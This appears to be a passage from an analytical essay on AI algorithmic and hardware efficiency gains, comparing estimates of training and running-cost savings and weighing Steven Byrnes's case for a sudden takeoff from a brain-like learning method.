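*saving from the new method ∝ C^(b/a − 1)*

If *b* equals *a*, the saving is the same at every scale. If *b* is 25% larger than *a*, every ten-thousandfold increase in compute multiplies the saving by ten, even without new inventions.

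The Transformer seems to work like this. In the experiments it was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at one level of performance and 29 times at a higher one. Extrapolating to the compute of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues arrive at this breakdown:

| Change | Saving at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 352-fold |
| Better balance between model size and amount of text | 3.7-fold |
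| Everything else they counted | 2.6-fold |
| All together | about 3,360-fold |

The first two changes depend on scale and account for 88% of the total, measured logarithmically because the gains multiply. The remaining gap to 22,000 is a factor of 6.5, which better data or many small improvements could plausibly fill.

This is a good explanation, but the evidence for it comes from tiny models, with at most 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI points out that the extrapolation covers about five powers of ten. Ho, who also wrote the Epoch AI article, calls one criticism of the original estimate potentially devastating, because it implies that the true rate of progress could be as much as nine times slower.

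Scale-dependence also makes the rate of progress depend on the baseline. For a series of ever larger Transformers that use only part of the network for each token, efficiency measured against LSTMs rises by about 63% a year. Measured against ordinary Transformers, the same models are always about twice as efficient, so the rate of progress is zero. Both figures are correct, but only the second is much use to a developer who already has Transformers and wants to know what better methods will bring next.

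An improvement that works only at large scale won't help someone much on a small computer, which lowers the value of what earlier developers missed and so weakens the argument about untaken gains. But it may also look useless in a small test, which makes it easier to miss and so strengthens the argument. For example, developers corrected the balance between model size and amount of training text only in 2022. Byrnes thinks this was partly because the mistake mattered little until training runs became huge, and partly because finding it required many expensive training runs.

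The distortion should be much smaller over short periods than in a comparison across eleven years. Davidson (2026) uses invented numbers to show why in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* A company trains a model with 10^25 calculations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. The old methods would have needed 10^26 to match the new model, so the new methods look 3.3 times as efficient. If the company tests the new methods with 10^25 calculations, it might find that the old ones need 2.5 × 10^25 to match them, a 2.5-fold gain. The difference between the two estimates is due to scale.

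### GPT-2 for $73

OpenAI trained GPT-2, an early language model, in 2019 for about $43,000. The programmer Andrej Karpathy's nanochat now matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests after three hours on eight chips, at a cost of $73. That is a roughly 600-fold fall in seven years. Byrnes suggests how it might divide up:

| Source of the saving | Factor | Share on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
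| Cheaper hardware | 6 | 28% |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 | 25% |
| Hardware optimisation | 2.5 | 14% |
| Better data | 8 | 33% |

In this breakdown, hardware optimisation contributes least. But only the hardware figure comes from a measured trend. Byrnes chose the others to be plausible and to multiply to 600. A split with 5 for optimisation and 4 for data would fit the total equally well.

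Experiments do support a large role for data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using different combinations of publicly known training methods and public text collections from various years between 2019 and 2025. Better data saved a factor of 12 and better methods a factor of 3.7. The 2019 collection consisted of web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The 2025 collection drew on far more of the web, and its makers had trained a program to pick out text that improves a model's performance.

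These savings don't simply multiply either. Multiplying 12 by 3.7 gives 44, but Patel and Han's combined figure is 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. If nanochat's savings don't simply multiply either, the four factors in Byrnes's breakdown can't all be what each change would have saved on its own.

Data may also matter less for large models. Developers have to choose the text carefully for a small model because it has little capacity, but a large one can learn from almost everything. Patel and Han think the main value of better methods was to make large training runs possible. Without FlashAttention and various tricks that keep training stable, the biggest runs would have run out of memory, broken down or taken far too long. A comparison of small models does not capture this benefit, which is a reason to think that hardware optimisation has contributed more than its 14%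 in the GPT-2 breakdown. GPT-2 was small enough to train without most of it.

Beren had already attributed most of the progress to data in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, arguing that "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for whatever compute doesn't explain. Others think this understates the contribution of new methods. One reply to Byrnes, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, puts the gain from one new training procedure, Muon, at about twofold. It also describes a more than tenfold gain on a test of everyday reasoning, achieved without distillation or AI-generated text. Better selection of ordinary text could still account for part of this larger gain.

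### How fast methods and data are improving now

Estimates of the yearly gain differ widely, partly because they measure different things.

| Estimate | Gain per year | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 1.6-fold | Small models, public methods and data |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1-fold | Predicting text, 2012–2023 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3-fold | Predicting text, 2012–2023 |
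| Dario Amodei, 2025 | about 4-fold | New methods and more efficient use of hardware |
| Ho and colleagues, December 2025 | 6-fold | Results on many tests |
| Epoch AI's best guess | 10-fold | All stages of training |

The last of these has an 80% range of twofold to fiftyfold, and Ho suggests that his estimate could easily change.

Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed that the rate in 2025 was fourfold a year. Byrnes doubts this figure because seven years at that rate would give about a 16,000-fold gain, and he finds even 3,000-fold hard to believe for a period in which every leading language model was a Transformer. The seven-year total is not a fair test of Amodei's guess, though, since Amodei said that the rate had probably sped up. Byrnes also suspects that Amodei counts some gains twice, which could well inflate the figure. For example, when engineers bring a larger cluster back from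 40% to 60% utilisation, they may record a 1.5-fold improvement in software, although the company has already counted the extra chips at full value.

The higher estimates also include gains that have little to do with predicting text. *What's going on with AI progress and trends* (2025) guessed that methods were improving about 4.5-fold a year overall but less than threefold on text prediction alone, because developers had turned to reinforcement learning and better data. In December 2026, Anthropic published figures for three successive versions of its Claude Sonnet model. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), the three were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of ability.

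Progress in text prediction may have accelerated recently. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examine 13 OpenAI models and find that since early 2026 the models' prediction error on the company's own code has fallen about seven times as fast as it did from 2022 to 2025. The models' measured capabilities have not accelerated nearly as much, and researchers disagree about why.

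Anthropic attributes much of its progress to better methods. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) explains the modest training compute of the company's recent models by rapid algorithmic progress, and argues that compute is no longer enough to judge a model's ability. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, likewise said that better algorithms accounted for a large part of the recent gains (自由時報, *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法*, 2026). Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that were the best in the world at the time, took fewer than 10^26 calculations to train. That is less than a fifth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025.

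Hardware optimisation can't explain this difference. Chips at 30% utilisation take twice as long as chips at 60%, but they perform the same number of useful calculations by the end. The saving must have come from better algorithms, better data or both.

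## Whether optimisation comes before or after human-level ability

Large savings from optimisation support the argument for a sharp takeoff only if developers don't make them until AI reaches human level. Developers would wait that long only if the savings were worth little to them before then or weren't yet possible.

### What a saving is worth

When compute limits what a developer's AI can do, the developer has a strong reason to optimise before its AI reaches human level. If a company with 100,000 chips finds a way to do the same training in half the chip time, it gains as much as it would from another 100,000 chips, which it may be unable to buy at any price during a shortage.

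How strong depends on the size of its budget:

*net gain = spending on compute × share saved − cost of the engineering*

The table shows the first part of this, before the cost of the engineering.

| Saving | Firm spending $1 billion a year | Group with one $200,000 training run |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $100 million | $20,000 |
| Tenfold (90%) | $900 million | $180,000 |

If finding the 10% takes $20 million worth of engineers, the firm saves a net $80 million. It would break even with a compute budget of $200 million. For the small group, $20,000 pays an engineer for perhaps a month, which is seldom long enough to find 10%. But $180,000 could pay for most of a year, and the first version of a program often contains something so wasteful that fixing it takes much less. Large, easy gains are therefore worthwhile even for small groups, while the many smaller gains that remain are usually worthwhile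 only at scale.

A few small gains are nearly free. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* mentions that people competing to train a small language model as fast as possible got a 9% speed-up in 2024 just by updating PyTorch, a standard programming library. Most other small gains cost more, but the leading developers can now afford to look for almost any of them. A $20 million project that saves 0.2% of a bill like Anthropic's, which is nearly $10 billion a quarter, pays for itself within three months.

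These sums understate the incentive for a developer who would rather train a better model than spend less. After a tenfold cut in training costs, the small group's $200,000 buys a training run that would previously have cost $2 million.

Time matters as well as money. Postponing a run to improve its software gets the finished model sooner if:

*days of delay < length of the run in days × share of time saved*

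It makes sense to delay a 100-day run by up to 50 days to get a twofold speed-up, or by up to 10 days to get a 10% saving. Even a tenfold speed-up saves less than three days on a three-day run, so a researcher with a new idea will usually run the slow version until they want to run it a hundred times.

### Optimisation on the way up

IBM paid for an extreme form of hardware optimisation before it had a chess computer that could beat the world champion. Feng-hsiung Hsu, who began the project as a student in the 1980s, designed a chip that did nothing but search chess positions. After Deep Blue lost its first match against Kasparov in 1996, the team redesigned the chip and roughly doubled the machine's speed, to about 200 million positions a second. Deep Blue then won the rematch. Designing a chip is much more expensive than rewriting software for an existing one, but chess programs get stronger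 fairly predictably as they get faster, so the team had a good idea of how much a faster chip would improve Deep Blue's play.

Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, who built AlexNet at the University of Toronto, had a far smaller budget than IBM. Krizhevsky wrote his own code to run the network on graphics chips, and the three trained it on two gaming cards in five to six days. They reported that the cards' memory and the training time they were willing to tolerate limited the network's size. This fits the small group in the table, which can't afford to pursue a 10% speed-up but gains a lot from a big one.

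AlexNet also partly supports the other side. Nvidia had released the tools for this kind of programming in 2007. A few groups had used them for neural networks since then, but most computer vision researchers were working on other methods, so a large gain went mostly unused for about five years. Still, Krizhevsky used it before the breakthrough, which might not have happened in 2012 without it.

For large language models, the best evidence is their utilisation in training.

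| Model | Year | Utilisation in training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 2020 | 21% |
| Gopher (DeepMind) | 2021 | 33% |
| PaLM (Google) | 2022 | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 2024 | 38–43% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | about 35% |

Google's engineers calculated the first three figures, and Meta published its own. The last one follows from what DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, published about its model. For each of 14.8 trillion tokens, training used 37 billion parameters and about six calculations per parameter, or 3.3 × 10^24 calculations in all. This took 2.66 million chip-hours, so each chip averaged 3.4 × 10^14 calculations a second, against a stated maximum of 9.9 × 10^14 for 16-bit numbers. (DeepSeek did most of its multiplications with 8-bit numbers, for which the maximum is twice as high. By that standard, utilisation was only 17%.)

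GPT-3 is the least efficient of these by the usual measure, and matching PaLM's efficiency would have given OpenAI only a little over a twofold gain. None of these companies could have gained anything close to a thousandfold by optimising its code.

American export rules limited DeepSeek to a version of Nvidia's chips with slower links between them, so its engineers wrote low-level code that used a reserved part of each chip to pass data between chips while other calculations continued. The whole training run took 2.8 million chip-hours, worth about $5.6 million at $2 an hour, not counting earlier experiments. Meta used about 31 million chip-hours to train Llama 3.1 405B on chips that calculate at the same speed.

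That elevenfold difference came almost entirely from needing fewer calculations, mainly because DeepSeek's model uses only about a twentieth of its parameters for each token. DeepSeek's utilisation was no higher. The low-level work still mattered because a design like this sends a lot of data between chips, and with careless code the chips would have spent much of their time waiting for it. The hardware optimisation therefore let DeepSeek use a more efficient method, and DeepSeek needed both before it had a competitive model.

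Large developers may also make gains early that smaller ones miss for years. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* compares DeepMind's Gopher from 2021 with two open families of models from 2023, Cerebras-GPT and Pythia. Gopher reached the same score on a test of everyday reasoning with about a tenth of the compute. DeepMind's published description doesn't obviously explain the difference, which may come from its data. Pythia's makers mainly wanted models that were easy to study, so the comparison is a bit unfair. But it suggests that a small group can want a tenfold reduction in compute but not know how to achieve it.

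The easiest gains in language models are now gone, at least for the leading developers. Tadepalli (2026), *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives two examples: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of text. Developers can make each of these gains only once, and they made both while their models were still well below human level in most kinds of work.

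### Reasons to wait

The calculations so far assume that a developer knows which method it will use. If it might abandon the method next month, it should multiply the saving by the chance of keeping it. The $20 million project that saves $100 million then breaks even at a 20% chance. A researcher who tries fifty ideas and expects to keep one or two would waste effort by optimising them all. Nearly all of the ideas start partly optimised, though, because they use the same fast routines for multiplying matrices and moving data.

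Optimising is also easier with a fixed target. Before anyone has a human-level system, an engineer who makes a model more efficient can't be sure what it has lost, because nobody knows which of its features matter. Once the system exists, the engineer can remove a part, run the same tests and see whether the score drops.

The financial incentive to optimise also grows with spending. A group that gets a startling result from a $200,000 prototype might have $1 billion to spend the next year, and a 10% saving on the same method would then be worth 5,000 times as much. Running costs are likewise small until a system has many users. At one cent per answer, a system that gives a thousand answers a day costs $3,650 a year to run, which is too little to justify hiring a team to reduce it, while one that gives a billion answers a day costs $3.65 billion a year.

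Distillation can't come first at all, since it needs the outputs of a stronger model.

In the 2014 reading group, the participant who expected thousandfold speed-ups argued that if the first human-level AI needed all the hardware it was running on, its developers would have strong incentives to make it run on less. A hardware overhang would therefore probably appear soon afterwards, even if there had been none at the start.

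This argument seems right about the incentives, but the size of the overhang depends on how inefficient the first version is. A developer who changes a few parts of last year's language model keeps nearly all of last year's optimisations. The reasons for delaying optimisation apply fully only to a method that is new, takes few resources to try and is not yet trusted.

### What happened after the first success

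AlphaGo is the best example of large gains that came late.

| Program | Chips used in play | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan, October 2015 | 176 graphics chips | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee, March 2016 | 48 of Google's AI chips | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master, January 2017 | 4 of Google's AI chips | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, October 2017 | 4 of Google's AI chips | 5,185 |

The move from graphics chips to Google's own chips came before the match with Lee Sedol. The reduction from 48 chips to 4 came within ten months after it, while the program also became much stronger. (The count ignores any difference between generations of chip.) Most of this improvement came from more efficient algorithms. DeepMind replaced its separate networks for suggesting moves and judging positions with a single, deeper network and used a better training method. So in Go, after a program had beaten one of the best players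 in the world, it was still possible to make the program much stronger and run it on far fewer chips. DeepMind had been working on the problem for only about two years, and for the match it used a lot of hardware to run a design that was still changing quickly.

Chess and image recognition also had large later gains, but these took longer. In 2006, nine years after Deep Blue's win, the program Deep Fritz beat the world champion Vladimir Kramnik on an ordinary computer. It examined about 8 million positions a second, a twenty-fifth as many as Deep Blue. For images, *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) cites an estimate that by 2019, researchers could match AlexNet's performance with 97.7% less training compute. That is a 43-fold saving in seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year.

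Costs have fallen much faster for recent language models. The ARC-AGI-1 test consists of small visual puzzles that people find fairly easy. OpenAI's o3-preview scored about 75% on it in December 2024. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* puts the cost at $27 per task, compared with about $5 for a person. *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025) reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro got the same score eleven months later for $0.49 per task, but gives o3-preview's cost as $200. The cost therefore fell by a factor of about 55 if the $27 figure is right, or about 400 if the $200 figure is. Either way, AI went from costing at least five times as much as a person to about a tenth as much in under a year.

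One puzzle test could be unusual, but *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) uses a broader set of prices, from April 2024 to November 2025. It multiplies the number of tokens each model used on a test by the lowest available price per token, then estimates how fast the cost of reaching a given score was falling. The token count matters because reasoning models can use so many tokens that an answer is expensive even when the price per token is low.

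Among the models that offered the best value at the time, the cost of achieving a given score fell about fivefold a year on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, and about twelvefold a year on competition mathematics. The estimate for software engineering was also about fivefold, but with only 13 data points, it is consistent with no improvement.

Some of this comes from companies accepting smaller profits and from cheaper chips, not from efficiency. To remove the effect of competition, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open models, which any company can download and sell access to, so nobody can charge much more than the cost of running them. Prices for these models fell about 4.6-fold a year on both science and mathematics. After an adjustment for chips becoming 30% cheaper each year, about threefold remains, which they attribute to better algorithms in a broad sense that includes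 data and distillation. The result depends on choosing the best-value models. Across all the open models, the adjusted figure for science was 0.85, which means no measurable progress.

Tadepalli combines four estimates and gets a similar rate, about 2.5-fold a year. The estimate that most affects this result also comes from Gundlach's work on prices, so the result isn't independent confirmation.

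Higher estimates usually ignore the number of tokens. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) quotes an estimate that the cost of running models of equal ability falls by a factor of ten each year, and adds that DeepSeek's January 2025 model cost about a tenth of the usual price to run. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price per token for equal performance fell by a factor of ten or more between April 2023 and March 2025.

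The cost fell fastest for the highest scores. In the top group of science scores, it fell 31-fold a year, compared with 1.7-fold in the lowest group. High scores are also the most recent, so we would expect this pattern if developers make many of the savings soon after an ability first appears. Gundlach and colleagues suggest distillation as one possible cause. Byrnes thinks distillation is the main reason running costs have fallen at all, because small models that learn from the best models improve along with them and pass scores that used to require a large model.

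The hardware needed for a given ability shrinks at a similar pace. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that a single gaming chip costing under $2,500 could run models as good as the world's best from six to twelve months earlier. For example, users in 2024 rated Google's Gemma 2, which has 27 billion parameters, slightly higher than the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which Epoch AI lists at 1.8 trillion.

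Test scores probably overstate the small models' ability, because their developers are more likely to optimise them for particular tests. The same problem affects open models in general. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts open models four months behind the best closed models as of May 2026. But *How far behind are open models*, which compares 17 tests, finds a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see.

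### Frontier and catch-up efficiency

All of these falls compare a later system with an earlier one that had already reached the same level. They measure *catch-up efficiency*, the savings in repeating an ability that somebody already has. Only *frontier efficiency*, the savings that help a developer reach a new ability first, brings human-level AI closer. It can be much lower than catch-up efficiency, because a developer who is catching up knows the goal is possible and can train on the leader's outputs and copy leaked or published methods.

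*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the highest estimate of catch-up efficiency. For each of several scores on an index of ability, it finds the models that reached that score with less training compute than any before them, and fits a line to show how quickly the compute needed fell. A weighted average of the results is about 60-fold a year for 2023 to 2025, and the median is 16-fold. The post's overall estimate, which also takes other research into account, is 20-fold, with an 80% range from 2-fold to 200-fold.

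A comparison of two models from the Chinese company Alibaba shows how this can happen. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, took about a tenth as much compute to train and did better on tests. At that rate, the training compute needed would fall about 40-fold a year. But Alibaba trained the newer model partly on the outputs of larger ones, and its training total leaves out the compute used for those larger models. The newer model also reasons at length before it answers, so it takes more compute to run. Part of the reduction in training compute was therefore offset when the model was run, and another part relied on compute already used for the larger models.

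One critic objected that wasteful models were driving the result. If the first company to reach a score does so by using a lot of compute on an inefficient method, the next company to reach it will look very efficient by comparison. For example, xAI's Grok 3 was the first model in the data to reach one of the higher scores, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched it with far less compute about a week later, which was too soon for methods to have improved that much.

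This objection is weaker than it sounds, because removing Grok 3, Grok 4 and Llama 3.1 405B, the other models the critic had blamed, lowered the average only to 44-fold and left the median at 16-fold. The critic accepted that the original claim was wrong but still considered the method unreliable, because the rates for individual scores ranged from 2-fold to nearly 30,000-fold. The index also includes newer tests that recent developers had aimed for and earlier developers hadn't. The two sides made similar forecasts for the following year, 20-fold from MIRI and about 13-fold from the critic.

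Ho had reached a similar view of this method. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) is the source of the sixfold yearly estimate that Ho and colleagues published in December 2025. It puts many tests on one scale so that models can be compared even if they have no tests in common. The paper also includes a direct calculation much like MIRI's, with results ranging from 2-fold to 400-fold a year and a median of about 10-fold. Ho and colleagues put it in an appendix because they didn't trust it. Catch-up in training compute seems to be well above threefold a year, but nobody knows by how much.

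Savings this large would make a big difference if they were available at the frontier. Training compute grows about fivefold a year. With a threefold gain in efficiency, effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, which is Greenblatt's estimate. The table shows how his crossing time, from the middle of a large profession to its best member, changes at higher rates.

| Efficiency gain per year at the frontier | Growth in effective compute | Time to cross |
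|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 15-fold | 3.5 years |
| 20-fold | 100-fold | 2.1 years |
| 60-fold | 300-fold | 1.7 years |

Anyone who mistook the 60-fold rate for frontier efficiency would therefore expect AI to cross the human range about twice as fast as Greenblatt's estimate implies.

Efficiency gains at the frontier are harder to measure, because nobody trains models with last year's methods at this year's scale. GPT-5 is one example of such a gain. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* cites the finding that OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than to train GPT-4.5, an earlier and less capable model, by doing more late-stage training on a smaller model. OpenAI saved this compute in order to reach a higher ability, before it had the better model.

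### Cheaper copies or greater ability

The same improvement can do either job. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes it as a shift in the curve that relates compute to ability. A developer can stay at the old ability and use less compute, or keep using the old amount and get a more capable model. A better training method that arrives after human-level AI could therefore still raise ability, provided that it works for the largest models. Distillation mostly can't be used in this way. (There is a partial exception. A model that reasons for a long time gives better answers than it would give quickly, so a developer can train it on those answers and repeat the process.)

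Savings in running a model let a developer run more copies or let each copy reason for longer. Longer reasoning improves results, but often not by much. On competition mathematics, Gundlach and colleagues found that a run costing ten cents did about as well as a one-dollar run had done three months earlier. If that relation holds in general, a tenfold saving spent entirely on longer reasoning is worth about three months of progress. A tenfold saving in training at the frontier would be worth about ten months at Greenblatt's rate. Longer reasoning mattered more on the science test, where about half of the apparent progress was associated with higher spending.

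Developers have been spending much more. The cost of running whichever model had the highest score rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year, even as the cost of any given score fell. If prices fall tenfold but the next record needs a hundred times as much reasoning, for example, the record costs ten times as much. In September 2026, a given score again became cheaper to reach while the newest model cost more per token. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests models, found that GPT-6 Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on its index of ability for about 40% of the cost per task, although OpenAI charged 2.5 times as much per token as for its older GPT-5.6 Sol.

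Extra copies are no substitute for abilities that none of them have. Tadepalli points out that the usual economic models of research imply that enough first-year students could replace Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's original GPT models. In Tadepalli's own model, AI can do some research tasks and not others, and the most that unlimited free AI labour can add is:

*largest possible research output / output of people alone = (1 − share of tasks AI can do)^(−1/(1 − σ))*

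Here σ measures how easily one task can substitute for another, and Tadepalli's central value is 0.61. With that value, the limit is about sixfold if AI can do half of the tasks and about 370-fold if it can do 90% of them, however cheap the AI becomes. Cheap copies are therefore worth far more once AI can do nearly all of the tasks, so savings after human-level AI could matter more than earlier savings of the same size.

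Some later improvements raise ability directly. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov found that among open reasoning models whose underlying networks were equally good at predicting text, measured ability still rose about half as fast over time as that of the best open models (range 35% to 75%). Kaplan notes that predicting text measures only the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning. So developers have kept getting a good deal of extra ability from networks of a given quality, though Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for the best closed models.

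The software around a finished model can also help. In ARC Prize's tests, preserving GPT-6 Astra's earlier reasoning between requests brought it a near-perfect score and cut the cost of the run at its highest effort by a third, from $26,098 to $17,332. Such a change takes far less time than training a new model, and this kind of late gain fits a sharp takeoff best. But OpenAI had already designed the feature for its own models, so it had not left this gain for others to discover.

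Developers, then, usually start by writing efficient low-level code, raising utilisation, improving training methods and cleaning their data, because these savings bring a more capable model within reach. Distillation, smaller models, cheaper serving and lower profit margins come later, and mostly reduce the cost of what the model can already do. Work on reinforcement learning and the surrounding software raises ability at both stages.

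If the machines that trained the first human-level model could run 58,000 copies of it, as in the earlier example, two further years of threefold annual efficiency gains would let the same chips run about half a million. But earlier models would have become cheaper to run at much the same rate, so anyone following prices would expect this. A much bigger surprise is possible if human-level AI comes from a small group with a new method that it has had neither the money nor the reason to optimise.

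## A new kind of AI that works suddenly

In June 2025, Steven Byrnes predicted that somebody will eventually find a learning method like the human brain's, quite different from a language model's, and that it will go from seeming irrelevant to being superintelligent in two years at most. He defines superintelligence as AI that works things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. A single training run might even take the method from one stage to the other within a week.

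He guesses that the step from the first impressive results to superintelligence will take between 0 and 30 person-years of research. Thirty person-years is sixty people working for six months. *AI 2027*, a well-known forecast based on language models, puts the same step at millions of person-years.

Byrnes also expects the method to need very little computing power, about a thousandth of what OpenAI used to train GPT-4. That would be about 2 × 10^22 calculations. An Nvidia H100 chip at 40% utilisation performs about 4 × 10^14 useful calculations a second, so 40 of them could finish in two weeks, for about $27,000 if each chip rents for $2 an hour. He thinks one gaming chip could run the finished system at human speed. He puts the discovery 5 to 25 years away, but says nobody really knows.

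Byrnes makes the strongest current case for a large gap between superintelligence and its predecessors. He thinks the best version of the new method a year or two before superintelligence might do nothing that interests anyone outside a small research field. Language models would be much more capable by then, but as a different kind of system, they would give little warning of what the new one could do.

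### Byrnes's grounds

Byrnes's main evidence is the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. He thinks it is a fairly uniform learning system that starts out random, with about 100 million repeating units of roughly six layers each. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about what the layers do, and nobody has turned one into a simulation with any practical use today. But the design must be fairly compact, because the human genome has only about 25,000 genes, which also have to specify the rest of the body. People with essentially the same brains as their ancestors on the savannah invented farming, science and rockets. Byrnes concludes that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that researchers have not found and that language models lack.

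The cortex does prove that some physical system can learn this way. It is weaker evidence that the method is simple or cheap. One commenter thought it odd to argue for a simple core by pointing to brains, which look messier than language models. Another noted that the brain has roughly 100 trillion connections. At one byte each they would take up 100 terabytes, about 3,000 times the memory of a gaming chip with 32 gigabytes. (That treats each connection as one parameter, which may be wrong. Byrnes bases his lower estimate on his own view of what the brain is calculating.)

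Others doubted that the cortex is what language models are missing. One quoted the researcher Beren Millidge's view that machine learning research has already uncovered many of the cortex's secrets. Another suspected that the cortex and a language model do roughly the same thing, and that the important differences between the brain and a language model lie in older parts of the brain. If so, human-level AI might be a language model with some additions, and developers would probably notice that each useful addition improved their existing products.

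Byrnes next argues that language models learn by imitation. When a phrase appears in some context in its training data, a model becomes more likely to produce that phrase in that context. A person who hears something baffling says "huh?" rather than repeating it. Imitation makes a model useful early, but Byrnes thinks it leaves no clear way to go far beyond what people already know.

A brain-like system would have no such head start and would have to learn from nothing, as AlphaGo Zero did. Byrnes thinks that whatever could stop it from reaching superintelligence would also stop it from using language and doing useful intellectual work. He gives the example of Nicaraguan Sign Language, which deaf children created without real access to a language with grammar. He says a language model trained without any grammatical text would never produce a grammatical language. A commenter replied that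 groups of simple AI agents, trained together from scratch, have developed rudimentary languages.

Language models also make it harder for a new method to attract money or attention until it does something they can't. In an interview in early 2026, Byrnes compared language models to aeroplanes and the new method to a rocket. A new heat tile for rockets is real progress, but it doesn't improve any aeroplane. Similarly, people may dismiss research that supplies one part of a brain-like system because it doesn't improve language models.

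Finally, Byrnes thinks AI could go far beyond human level. Once developers have a system that learns as well as a person, they can make it larger and faster, give it more curiosity, copy it and merge what the copies learn. He imagines the result as a million very fast copies of the mathematician John von Neumann, communicating directly with one another. They wouldn't know everything at first, but could learn a new subject in a day.

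### A sharp takeoff without neglected gains

None of this requires developers to have neglected hardware optimisation. Byrnes expects them to make the easy efficiency gains early, probably while the method still seems irrelevant. He asks why anyone would train a model for a year when a few months' work could make the training much faster.

Byrnes still predicts a sharp takeoff, because he doesn't see a long series of further improvements that would slow it down. If extra speed, scale or copying is so valuable, then by Christiano's argument developers will use it before AI reaches human level, to make up for weaknesses elsewhere. Byrnes accepts that an easy source of ability won't be what limits progress, but then something else must be. A gradual takeoff would require an obstacle that lets the AI do impressive things yet keeps it short of superintelligence even after hundreds of person-years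 of work, and he can't think of one. If researchers get stuck on a detail, he expects them to find help in 100,000 existing papers on how the brain works, which will be much easier to use once somebody understands the basic method.

This is a fair challenge to anyone who simply assumes that progress will be gradual. However, it is only weak evidence that progress will be sudden, because an obstacle can take years to remove even if nobody could have named it in advance. Obstacles are especially hard to predict for a method that nobody has invented yet.

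In Bostrom's terms, Byrnes expects low recalcitrance from the first impressive result to superintelligence. Ordinary research effort would then be enough for a sharp takeoff, even if the AI did nothing to improve itself. People who expect a sharp takeoff from language models usually think recalcitrance is high and rising, but effort will rise faster.

Byrnes therefore needs only one of the original argument's three premises, the one about weak predecessors. A commenter pointed out in 2014 that the argument needs a separate reason to expect a jump, and Byrnes supplies one. Spare hardware would then make the jump bigger. He expects there to be enough chips to run hundreds of millions of human-speed copies by the time the method works, mostly because people will have bought the chips for other purposes.

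If his estimate of the computing power is right, the missing idea has been the bottleneck for years. OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020 with about 15 times as many calculations as he thinks the new method needs. This matches the case Shulman and Sandberg describe in which AI arrives late and the takeoff is sharp.

The chips would also have to suit the new method, which one commenter doubted. Scott Alexander gives some reason to think they would. His essay *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) is about how much of a new paradigm human-level AI needs. He arranges the history of AI as a family tree, from neural networks in the 1950s through modern deep learning in about 2010 to the Transformer in 2017 and reasoning models in 2024. A new kind of AI could branch off at any of these points. Alexander thinks it will very likely use neural networks, since the brain is one, and probably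 deep learning too.

A late branch makes the new system more similar to existing AI and so more likely to run on today's chips, which enlarges the overhang. But this similarity also makes a sudden arrival less likely, because developers are more likely to be able to combine the system with language models and could then benefit from a half-finished version.

### How quickly a field reaches its ceiling

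*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, February 2026) relates Byrnes's forecast to a disagreement between two schools of thought. The quick-ceiling school holds that people working on a machine-learning problem soon get close to the best efficiency their data and hardware allow, leaving aside new paradigms, which Byrnes regards as attempts to do something different. The long-series school holds that a great many improvements are possible, which together raise efficiency by orders of magnitude but take many thousands of person-years to find.

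Byrnes mostly agrees with the quick-ceiling school, which he loosely associates with Christiano, but the two reach opposite conclusions about takeoff because they differ on where the ceiling is. If the ceiling stays only a little above what current systems can do and rises as developers buy more computers, quick optimisation keeps progress gradual. If it is already far above human level when somebody finds the right method, the takeoff consists of getting close to it quickly.

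Byrnes thinks the history of language models favours the quick-ceiling school, because he attributes less than a tenfold gain since 2018 to better learning algorithms other than the Transformer. But this depends on whether the Transformer counts as a new paradigm or an ordinary improvement. Gundlach and colleagues attribute a factor of 352 in a total gain of roughly 3,360-fold to replacing the older LSTM design with the Transformer. Excluding it leaves a gain of about tenfold, but including it gives the full 3,360-fold, which looks much more like a long series of improvements.

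He also mentions image recognition as a case he hadn't checked. Seven years after AlexNet, researchers could match it with less than a fortieth of the training compute, which seems to favour the long-series school. AlexNet's developers do not appear to have been close to their ceiling.

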